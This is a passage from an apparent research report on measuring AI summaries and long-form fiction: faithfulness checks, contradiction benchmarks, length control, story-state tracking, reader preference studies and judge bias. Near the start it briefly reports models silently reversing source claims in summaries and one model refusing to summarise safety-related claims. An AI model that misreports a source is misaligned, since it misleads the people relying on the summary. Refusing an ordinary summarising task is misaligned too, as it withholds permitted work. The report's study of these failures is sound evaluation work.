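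Checking summaries against outside knowledge can also hide errors. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of short documents that were identical except for their central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for 99% of the documents that agreed and 67% of those that conflicted. It often refused to summarise claims that touched on safety, whereas some other models reversed them without comment. A checker that accepts outside evidence could approve such a reversal because the new claim is true, even though the source states the opposite.

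Evaluators should check a summary of a novel only against the book. A faithful summary of an alternative history in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo must include his victory. Zahraei and colleagues used documents of about 264 words that imitated research findings, so their results don't show whether models would "correct" a novel's events to match real history.

### How far to trust the 2026 comparison

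The study by Liu and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that people still summarised better than leading models in spring 2026. Its evidence about books is more limited, because only one of its five datasets contains novels, and those are Chinese web serials. In a sample of 24 of these novels, the human summaries scored 0.40 points higher on informativeness and 0.34 points higher on faithfulness.

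The models may have seen some of the human summaries during training, which would have helped them. To check this, Liu and colleagues paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI, and the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. But the writers had only two hours per document. To finish a novel of 100,000 Chinese characters in that time, they would have had to read more than 800 characters a minute, with no time left to write. Either the texts were much shorter than that, the writers skimmed them, or the writers used AI despite the rule against it.

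Raters gave each summary a single score for faithfulness, so they may have overlooked individual errors. This probably doesn't explain the human lead, since they would have missed errors in both human and model summaries. If fluent writing makes errors harder to notice, the models that led on coherence would even have benefited. Liu and colleagues tested 787 candidate raters and admitted only 167, whose scores had to resemble those of five experts. This screened out careless raters, but it also means that the results reflect the experts' taste.

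Each model had one attempt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. When Liu and colleagues had the models list the most important claims before writing, the human summaries still won most comparisons, but their win rate fell from 71% to 66% on informativeness and from 68% to 65% on faithfulness.

The models' age is a bigger limitation. Liu and colleagues collected the summaries between March and May 2026 and describe their results as a snapshot. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, may do better, but research on faithfulness often uses older ones. The October 2026 paper by Zahraei and colleagues includes GPT-4o, and the November paper by Karkehabadi and colleagues uses small open models. Humans' lead in spring 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the best systems at the end of the year.

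### Measurements that would settle a milestone

The two main studies each leave out part of what a book-summary milestone requires. Kim and colleagues had readers check individual claims but included no human-written summaries, so it is unclear whether a person would have scored above or below 91%. Liu and colleagues included human summaries, but their raters judged each summary as a whole and software did the claim-by-claim checks. A decisive test would combine the two methods. People who had read a new book would check every claim in human and machine summaries against the book alone, without knowing which was which. They would also mark the key points each summary covered.

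The test must also specify whether a partly supported claim is an error. In *FABLES*, a summary of about 450 words contained 24 claims on average, so the 1,250-word summary in the milestone drafted earlier would contain about 68. Suppose a system makes independent errors at the rates that readers found for Claude 3 Opus. It would have an 83% chance of making at most two errors in that summary if only unfaithful claims count as errors, but a 5% chance if every claim that readers did not mark as faithful counts.

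To make at most two errors in 95% of its summaries, a system would need an error rate of about 1.2% per claim. Even an average of 98% faithful claims falls short of this standard, so the results should include the number of errors in each summary.

Readers for *FABLES* needed about 11 hours to carefully check five short summaries of a book they already knew. At that rate, three people checking a 1,250-word summary of each of 20 novels would need about 370 hours per system, plus about 400 hours to read the novels. An automatic checker could reduce the checking time by flagging doubtful claims for people to examine. The organisers would first have to test it on books of similar length to measure how many of the errors found by human readers it misses.

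## Measuring control and consistency in long stories

Evaluators can check a summary against its book, but a new story has no source, so they can only compare it with the request and with itself. They measure whether it is the requested length, follows the plan and stays consistent. Each needs its own score because a system can do well on one and badly on another. A 1,000-word story is easy to keep consistent but useless to someone who wanted a novel, and a long, consistent story can still end differently from the plan.

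### How ConStory-Bench finds contradictions

ConStory-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, tests stories for contradictions. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Li and colleagues used o4-mini to turn stories from seven public collections into these prompts. In 751 of them, the model being tested gets little more than a premise. In 432 it continues an opening, in 422 it expands an outline, and in 395 it connects a given beginning and ending.

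The benchmark covers 19 types of error in five groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | Snow falls on a day that began as a hot July afternoon |
| Characterisation | 4 | A man claims never to have met a woman he knew three chapters ago |
| World-building | 3 | A magician casts three great spells, though one should have exhausted her |
| Factual detail | 3 | Green eyes turn brown |
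| Narrative style | 3 | The narrator switches from "I" to "he" for no reason |

The model judge, o4-mini, reads each story with a separate set of instructions for each group. It picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and decides whether each pair is contradictory. For each contradiction it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict. It does not distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions.

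### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues count errors per 10,000 words. A story with two errors in 8,000 words scores 2.5. A model's score is the average across all its stories, and lower is better. The table shows four of the models. Instead of averaging the scores of individual stories, the final column divides each model's average number of errors by its average story length.

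| Model | Average words | Average errors per story | Published score | Average errors ÷ average length, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 0.41 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 0.73 |

The last two columns differ because the published score weights all stories equally, regardless of length. Li and colleagues illustrate their score with five imaginary stories.

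| Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |

The five stories' error rates average 1.43 per 10,000 words, but together the stories contain 6 errors in 32,800 words, or 1.83 per 10,000. Most of the difference comes from the 800-word story, which has 2% of the words but a fifth of the weight in the average. Without it, the two figures would be 1.79 and 1.88. The paper defines a model's score as the average of the rates, but its worked example uses the totals.

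For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average of the rates is the higher figure because its shorter stories had more errors per word than its longer ones. The choice of method can also change a ranking. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, is clearly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the published score but slightly ahead in the last column. Averaging the rates is suitable for comparing models across prompts, while dividing the totals is better for estimating how many errors a long text will contain.

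### Scoring length

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5-Reasoning, but its stories averaged 1,241 words and none reached 3,000. Ranking models by errors per story would have put the two in joint first place. Dividing errors by story length only partly corrects for this, because a story with no errors scores zero whether it is 800 or 8,000 words long.

Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models' stories for each prompt by word count divided by one plus the number of errors. GPT-5-Reasoning comes about third on average and GPT-4o between 17th and 18th. But this formula has no upper limit on length, so a 20,000-word story with one error, twice as long as the prompt allows, ties with an error-free 10,000-word story.

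Scoring length separately is simpler. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports length accuracy and variation over five runs of each prompt. Length accuracy is 100% minus the percentage by which the average length misses the target. Variation is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. One task required 100 sections and, judging by the accuracy figures, about 20,000 words.

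| Model | Average words | Length accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 4.8% | 33.9% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 31.6% | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest variation because it stopped almost immediately every time. Length accuracy can also mislead, because it uses the average length. Stories of 10,000 and 30,000 words would together score 100% against a target of 20,000, although each misses by half. The share of attempts within a fixed distance of the target would be more useful.

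The models in this test are old, and all of them failed when asked for more than 50 sections. GPT-5.6 Luna usually comes close to 10,000 words in a single pass, and Wan and Chen reached much greater lengths by having the model write one chapter at a time. A program counts the words in each chapter, and the model has to rewrite any chapter that is more than 20% off target. When the target was 100,000 words, their stories averaged 108,295 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 94,798 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

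Length is therefore a nearly solved problem for systems that write in chapters, although some could still miss a strict limit. The novel milestone drafted earlier allows 90,000 to 110,000 words, but one story that Wan and Chen describe in detail has 110,700.

### Scoring obedience to the plan

ConStory-Bench does not score whether a story follows its prompt. A model that ignored a required ending would not be penalised if its own ending was consistent with the rest of the story.

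He and colleagues tested whether models followed instructions by setting requirements for particular sections, such as a first word starting with a given letter, a keyword that must appear or a set theme. In the longest task, 100 of 500 sections had such requirements, and no model met them in more than 40 of the 100. A program can check the letter and the keyword with little room for dispute, but it can't check whether the heroine forgives her brother in chapter nine, which is closer to what a novelist's plan would specify.

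To assess plots, researchers mostly rely on a model judge. In WritingBench, a benchmark that several of these studies use, the judge writes five criteria for each prompt and scores the story on each from 1 to 10. For a prompt that required a story told purely in dialogue, one criterion was the absence of narration and another was how subtly the conversation revealed a stranger's purpose. The average therefore mixes instruction-following with literary quality. Wan and Chen report averages of about 9 out of 10, which doesn't show how many of a plan's 40 requirements a story would meet. Their systems write from a fixed outline, but Wan and Chen report no score for how closely the chapters followed it.

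*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans each scene before writing it. The plan records how the situation should change, for example from trust to betrayal, and what forces the change. A separate reviewer compares the finished scene with the plan and can require a correction or a full rewrite. Across four models, the system raised the average WritingBench score from 84.4 to 88.0 out of 100. Without the planning stages, the average was 85.8, so planning accounted for more than half of the gain.

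The same system, MUSE, made consistency worse. On 38 ConStory-Bench prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.5 made 0.07 errors per 10,000 words when it answered the prompt directly and 2.12 when it worked through MUSE. The other three models also did worse with MUSE, and with every model, four older multi-stage systems did worse than simple prompting. One possible reason is that MUSE writes each scene in a fresh session with only selected information about earlier scenes, so small details can get lost. No human readers took part, so Ma and colleagues can't say whether readers would notice the extra contradictions or prefer the better-planned stories anyway.

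### From 10,000 words to a novel

A novel of 100,000 words is ten times as long as the longest story that ConStory-Bench requests. If the error rate stayed the same at that length, GPT-5-Reasoning would make about one contradiction per novel (1.13 based on its score of 0.113, or 1.0 based on its average errors and length). If errors also occurred independently, about a third of its novels would have none (*e*^−1.13 = 0.32). Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make four or five contradictions per novel, and would rarely write one without any.

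Li and colleagues provide some support for a straight line, finding that errors rose roughly in proportion to length among the stories they tested, but those stories are short. If errors grew with the number of pairs of facts that could conflict, they would grow with the square of the length. A 100,000-word novel would then have about 11 contradictions, concentrated towards the end. Its last 10,000 words would have 19 times as many contradictions as a whole 10,000-word story (measuring length in thousands of words, 100² − 90² = 1,900, compared with 10² = 100).

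Wan and Chen's data can distinguish between these two possibilities. They used prompts from ConStory-Bench to produce stories of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them. In a trial, the judge read whole stories and reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The rate per word therefore appeared to halve between 20,000 and 100,000 words. They concluded that the judge was not listing every contradiction it should have found in such long texts.

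They then changed the task so that the judge still reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. This gives it a similar amount of text to search for errors at every story length. The exception is abandoned plot threads, which it still looks for across the whole story. The table shows the contradictions reported per 10,000 words for two ways of remembering the story so far.

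| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tracked state | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, tracked state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With a tracked state, the rate at the end of a 100,000-word story was 6% to 13% higher than in a 10,000-word story. With a summary, it was 29% to 41% higher. Both are far below the nineteenfold increase that the square would give. Most of the rise comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words, perhaps because the shortest stories include an opening, where there is little to contradict. So a straight line is a reasonable approximation for systems that write in chapters and keep a record of the story. Wan and Chen did not test it for a model that writes a whole novel in one pass,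 which is how GPT-5-Reasoning wrote its stories.

The level is a bigger problem for the projection than the slope. At 7.2 reports per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would have about 72 rather than the projected one. The figures come from different models, but the judge and its instructions seem to matter more. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing directly from ConStory-Bench prompts, and kept o4-mini as the judge. On five free-writing prompts with a minimum of 12,000 words, the model scored 1.3. On 100 prompts of the same kind at 10,000 words, Wan and Chen's judge gave it 6.2, even when they counted each type of error only once per story, as the benchmark's own code does. Five stories are too few for a precise comparison, but a fivefold gap is hard to explain by chance alone. The projection of one contradiction therefore estimates how many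 o4-mini would report in a novel, and a more thorough judge might find far more.

### Keeping track of the story

The tracked state in Wan and Chen's system is a structured record that the model updates after every chapter. One part describes each character's current location, aims, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. Another lists past events that may matter later. The third lists what the story has set up but not yet resolved, such as an unexplained clue or a promised confrontation, and the model removes an item when a chapter resolves it.

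The prompt for the next chapter contains the outline and this record but none of the earlier prose, although the model can search or reread earlier chapters. For the 110,700-word story, the final record had 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

The simpler method is to have the model rewrite a summary of the whole story after each chapter, but each rewrite can change a fact. One of Wan and Chen's stories concerns a videotape that harms only people born after 1990, so birth dates matter. In the summary version, a Dr Vale says early on that she was born in 1961. The summary later gave the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book her birth date is 6 February 1963. In the version with a tracked state, she was born in 1969, and her entry kept that year.

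A record preserves mistakes just as reliably. While writing a horror story, GPT-5.6 Luna changed Bishop Armitage's name to Bishop Haldane in the fifth chapter and put the new name in the record. The name Armitage never appeared again. The model could have searched the earlier chapters, but it almost never did. Wan and Chen suggest that future systems should check each new entry against the text.

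The record and the tools for consulting and correcting earlier chapters both reduced reported contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 20,000-word stories had 8.4 per 10,000 words with both, 9.4 without the record, 9.8 without the tools, and 10.9 with only a summary.

*ConWriter* checks each scene before the story moves on. It lists what must be true before the scene, what must change and what must not happen. If the draft breaks one of these conditions, the system rewrites only the sentences responsible, and it adds the scene to the record only after the scene passes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum of 12,000 words, this cut the error rate from 0.66 to 0.33, though the test used just 20 prompts. The method did not control length. The test set no maximum, and with another model, stories for one of the four tasks averaged 22,015 words.

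### Stories of 100 pages

*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) tested stories of about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). In its system, MAGNET, a language model plays each character and proposes an action. Another model rejects actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and Claude Opus 4.7 turns the best of the remaining actions into prose. A shared record tracks facts such as whether a character has revealed a letter.

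Two smaller models then acted as editors and listed faults. The table shows the average number of faults per story.

| System | 20 pages | 100 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 208.0 | 200.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120.3 | 106.4 |
| StoryBox | 104.9 | 105.4 |
| MAGNET | 84.0 | 86.4 |

The counts hardly change with length, but that doesn't mean the longer stories were as consistent as the shorter ones. At both lengths, the editors commented on the story as a whole, five random sections and five random sentences, so they examined a much smaller share of a 100-page story. The totals also include faults of rhythm, clarity and chapter endings, as well as failures of logic.

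The fairest comparison is with Claude Opus 4.7 alone, because the same model wrote the prose in both cases. StoryWriter and StoryBox used GPT-5.4, so their results may reflect the model as much as the method. Each length had only five stories. Without the shared record, the count for 20-page stories rose from 84 to 117, which fits what Wan and Chen found.

MAGNET is also poorly suited to following a plan. The user supplies the characters and an opening goal, and the system invents new goals from there. If the characters have not reached a goal after 15 steps, the system replaces it, and every 40 steps it moves the story into a new area, for example from a dispute at work to one in the family. This avoids repetition, but a novelist with a fixed ending could not rely on the system to reach it. A 100-page story costs about $30 with MAGNET, compared with $1.32 for a 100,000-word story by Wan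 and Chen's system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Errors the judge misses

To test their judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of the planted errors (55%), and 88% of the 622 errors it reported were correct. Two professional writers found only about 14% on average, but they read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar each, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful editor would find.

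If the judge misses natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, the projection for GPT-5-Reasoning rises from 1.13 contradictions per novel to about 1.8 (1.13 × 0.88 ÷ 0.55). This correction is rough. The 72 reports that matched no planted error come to 0.36 per story, four times the total the same judge reported for GPT-5-Reasoning's stories. Some of the 72 were probably real mistakes the model made by accident while writing the test stories.

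Wan and Chen's judge did much better on planted errors. It put 119 of 120 in the right group, including pairs of statements about 101,000 words apart. With a weaker judge, the share found fell from 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words to 53% in longer ones. But the planted statements were conspicuous, so the test doesn't measure how many subtle errors the better judge misses. The better judge also reported a contradiction in 6 of 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and it listed each planted error under an average of about four error types. The 72 reports projected for a novel could therefore include false alarms and several reports of the same mistake.

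### When the judge gets old

OpenAI released the judge, o4-mini, in April 2025, and the models it judges have improved since then. Suppose a model makes 0.2 errors per 10,000 words and the judge finds 55% of them, for a score of 0.11. If the next model makes the same number of errors but subtler ones, and the judge finds only 30%, the score falls to 0.06. Extending that trend would predict when o4-mini stops noticing errors rather than when models stop making them.

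In the *ConWriter* tests, o4-mini found no errors, a score of zero, in 20 stories by GPT-5.4-nano with a minimum of 3,000 words. At 12,000 words, it gave GPT-5.4-nano a score of 0.08 and the larger GPT-5 0.20. The smaller model may be more consistent, or its errors may be harder for o4-mini to detect. A score of zero also leaves no room to measure further progress.

Using a better judge or changing the instructions can raise scores instead. When Wan and Chen marked every chapter in a set of 10,000-word stories as text to search, the same judge reported nearly three times as many errors as when the chapters were unmarked. About the same proportion of the reports were correct. A forecaster who compared scores from before and after such a change would conclude that AI had become much worse at writing stories.

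The solution is to keep the old stories and have the new judge score them alongside the new ones. Wan and Chen have released their stories and the judge's output, so this can be done for their results. The milestone drafted earlier also requires a comparison with published novels, but neither they nor Li and colleagues ran their judge on any. A count of 72 contradictions in a machine's novel would be a good result if the judge reported 80 in a typical published thriller, but a poor one if it reported five.

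## Judging whether fiction is good

A machine-written story can follow its plan without consistency errors and still bore readers. To judge its quality, researchers usually show readers human and AI texts without saying which is which, and ask for a preference or a rating. Which text wins can depend on who the readers are, which human writers the AI is compared with, how long the texts are and how the question is worded.

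### Setting up a blind comparison

Researchers hide who wrote a story because a label can change what readers think of it. In Sears and Weisberg's preprint *Bot or not* (2026), 1,498 adults each read one story, written either by a person or by ChatGPT. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings when told that a person was the author. In two further experiments, 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart.

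The evidence is mixed on whether readers rate creative writing lower when it is labelled as AI-written. PsyPost, a website that reports psychology research, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, readers consistently gave poems and stories lower ratings when they believed a machine had written them. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 and those labelled as AI averaged 4.52, but with only about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

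The number of stories matters as well as the number of readers. The published version of *Bot or not* had 1,682 participants but only six stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Adding readers would make the result for those six stories more precise, but would not show whether it holds for other stories.

The result of a comparison between AI and human fiction can depend on which human writers are chosen. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that users had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated the stories on 11 qualities, and the ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of AI. Matching hobbyists on a forum is much easier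 than matching published novelists. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a harder test on his blog, a quiz that mixed AI stories with some by award-winning writers. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers still preferred the AI stories, though the quiz had only eight stories of about 350 words each.

As with summaries, the stories that score highest can depend on which quality readers rate. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) compared 12 very short stories in different tones. Clinical stories scored highest for adherence (5.95) and lowest for emotional resonance (3.54). Surreal stories scored highest for novelty, and melancholic ones for resonance.

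### Trained readers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same texts to two kinds of reader. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain, then wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

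Readers saw a human and an AI version of the same passage in random order. For quality, they chose the better-written one. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the version closer to it. The 28 writers were the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain. The trained readers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements.

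The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds of a reader choosing the AI extract divided by the odds of a reader choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 means readers chose AI more often. Every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the ratio is the square of AI's odds. If readers choose AI 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.8, the human odds are 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.35, and the odds ratio is about 8. Someone who mistook the ratio of 8 for ordinary odds would think AI had won eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

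The table shows both figures. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the ones for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

| AI method | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | AI extract chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompting | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompting | Trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% |
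| Prompting | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | Trained | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% |

When the AI was given ordinary prompts, trained readers chose the human extract nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI one. A forecaster could therefore have used the same 150 pairs of extracts to conclude that AI had or had not reached the milestone of "writing as well as trained writers", depending on which group's opinion counted.

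### What training on an author's books changed

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected text. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the contents of each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from their descriptions. They did not train on the passages that the human writers had imitated.

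After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the AI extracts, narrowly on quality and clearly on style. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed habits that had annoyed them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted extracts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently Pangram identified an extract as AI, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, while general readers did not mark down the detectable extracts. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link among trained readers before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

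*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal, with figures that look more dramatic. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The study does not independently confirm the reversal, because it used the same 28 writers and the same design, with a smaller group of 131 general readers. The 82.7% is also compatible with the figure of about 73% above, because it counts the majority verdict of three readers on each pair, which exaggerates a preference. If three readers vote independently and each has a 73% chance of choosing the human extract, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

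The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI extracts, one from each fine-tuned model. The researchers paired each with three human extracts, and a different set of 30 AI extracts might have moved the 58% preference several points either way. The two halves of the table also differ in more than fine-tuning, because the prompted extracts covered 50 authors and came from three models. In a fairer comparison, limited to the same 30 authors, fine-tuning typically raised AI's share of the quality votes by 13 percentage points, though for six authors it did not raise it at all.

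The task gave the fine-tuned models one advantage. Each had processed everything published by the author it was imitating, while the human writers had to imitate that author's voice, usually from 20 passages and whatever they had read before. Nobody compared the AI extracts with the authors' own passages, because readers might have recognised those or found them online. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could imitate Han Kang better than talented young writers could, but not that it could write as well as she does.

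Even so, the reversal shows that testing models with ordinary prompts can underestimate what somebody with a small budget could already get from them. The underlying model was the same GPT-4o used in the prompted comparison, so the improvement didn't require a new generation of models. Training the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length from the writers in the study, though the $81 excludes the human work of turning extracts into a book.

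### Why readers disagree

Researchers measure agreement between readers with kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. When readers judged the quality of the prompted extracts, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Two trained readers gave the same verdict on about 77% of pairs, compared with 61% expected by chance. Two general readers agreed on about 55%, compared with 51% by chance.

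General readers did prefer AI on average, but that average is a poor guide to any one reader's preference. Low agreement could mean that readers have different tastes, or that many of them chose carelessly. Chakrabarty and colleagues guarded against carelessness by excluding people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Another check would be to show readers some of the same pairs again weeks later, since people with firm but different tastes would repeat their choices more often than people who were guessing.

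The explanations suggest that the two groups were partly answering different questions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and pointed to particular images, the narrator's voice and what it revealed about a character. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. This is a fair complaint about readability, but Wallace is known for very long sentences, so it penalises the writer for imitating him well.

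Expert judgement has its own weaknesses. In later interviews, one writer who had preferred an AI extract admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". The experts also came from similar programmes in one country, so some of their agreement may reflect what those programmes teach. A publisher that wants to know what will sell should give more weight to general readers, and a prize committee should give more to experts. If a milestone mentions only "readers", it is unclear which group's judgement counts.

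### From an extract to a novel

An extract of 450 words is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length. They argue that a writer has to sustain voice and quality throughout a longer work, so a short passage isolates something essential, and that the models of the time could not write coherent long narratives. The second reason is weaker now that systems produce novel-length stories, though producing them doesn't show that they are good.

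A short extract leaves out most of what makes a novel succeed or fail. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that it may not reflect plot, character development or structure. Their study barely tested plotting, because the instructions specified what happened in each passage. Readers could not judge whether the writer would have thought of a good event, prepared for it 200 pages earlier or known when to end the book.

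Repetition is another problem that appears only in long texts. Readers may prefer an ornate paragraph about grief to a plain one when they compare the two directly, but they may give up on a book that has a similar paragraph in every chapter. A novel contains more than 200 passages of 450 words, and a model's passages could be preferred in most one-to-one comparisons even if nobody wants to finish the whole book.

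Large public quizzes have the same limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. The large number of readers makes that estimate precise, but it covers only what those readers thought of those passages.

Researchers could use published novels to test how well readers can judge a novel from an extract. One group would compare short extracts from pairs of novels, and another would try to read the whole books. If the first group's preferences did not predict which novels the second group finished, comparisons of extracts would be poor evidence about AI novels too. Until someone has done this, the closest substitute for reading a whole book is reading several extracts from it, including some from near the end.

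### Biases of model judges

Having people read whole novels is slow and expensive, so evaluators may want to use a model as the judge. Models that compare two texts can have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever text comes first or second. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time. If the AI story always comes first, it will appear to lead by 60 to 40. Evaluators can cancel this advantage by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same story wins twice, with all other results treated as ties. This doubles the number of comparisons.

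A judge's taste is harder to correct. Tutone and colleagues had an open-source model rate their 200 stories on the same scales the human readers used, again without telling it who had written them. The table shows the average ratings for four of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
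| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

None of the differences between the readers' ratings in the table is statistically significant, but the judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all 100 AI stories the maximum for creativity and fluency, so those scores could not show whether any of the five models wrote better than another.

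Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, a term that usually means a judge favours its own output. But the stories came from five different models, so the result looks more like a preference for machine-written prose in general. If so, the common remedy of choosing a judge from a different company than the writer would not be enough. However, the experiment used only one judge, and stronger ones may be less biased.

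The judge also ranked the human stories poorly against one another. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the readers' ranking and 0 means no relation to it, the judge scored 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration depends largely on detail, which is easier to recognise than whether a twist will surprise readers.

One likely cause is that the judge favours predictable text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so unusual wording raises it. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower marks from the judge on every quality, even originality and novelty. Such a judge puts human fiction at a disadvantage. In an experiment described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), people and five models wrote stories to match film clips. Measured with one of the models, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6, and the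 other models' stories had between 3.1 and 4.3. The human stories also scored highest on a combined measure of coherence, with 0.50 against 0.45 for the best models, so they weren't less predictable because they rambled.

People may share some of this taste. Readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues also gave slightly lower marks to stories with high perplexity, especially for effectiveness. General readers who praise prose for being easy to follow may also be rewarding low perplexity. A judge trained to imitate general readers' choices would be a better guide to popular taste, but it could still miss what an expert values.

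*LitBench* (2026) tested AI judges against human preferences in 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. That may be accurate enough to compare two systems over hundreds of stories if the mistakes fall equally on both. If the judge consistently favours one system, adding more stories makes the result look more certain without removing the bias. Before using a judge to compare AI with people, researchers should check it on pairs of human and AI stories that readers have already compared.

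### Creativity checklists

An evaluator can judge creativity in parts instead of giving one overall verdict. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing has 14 yes-or-no tests in four groups: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The pacing test, for example, checks whether the story speeds up and slows down time appropriately and with balance. A writer might cover several years in a paragraph, then spend a page on a glass falling to the floor. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) reports that human experts agree moderately well on single tests and strongly on the total.

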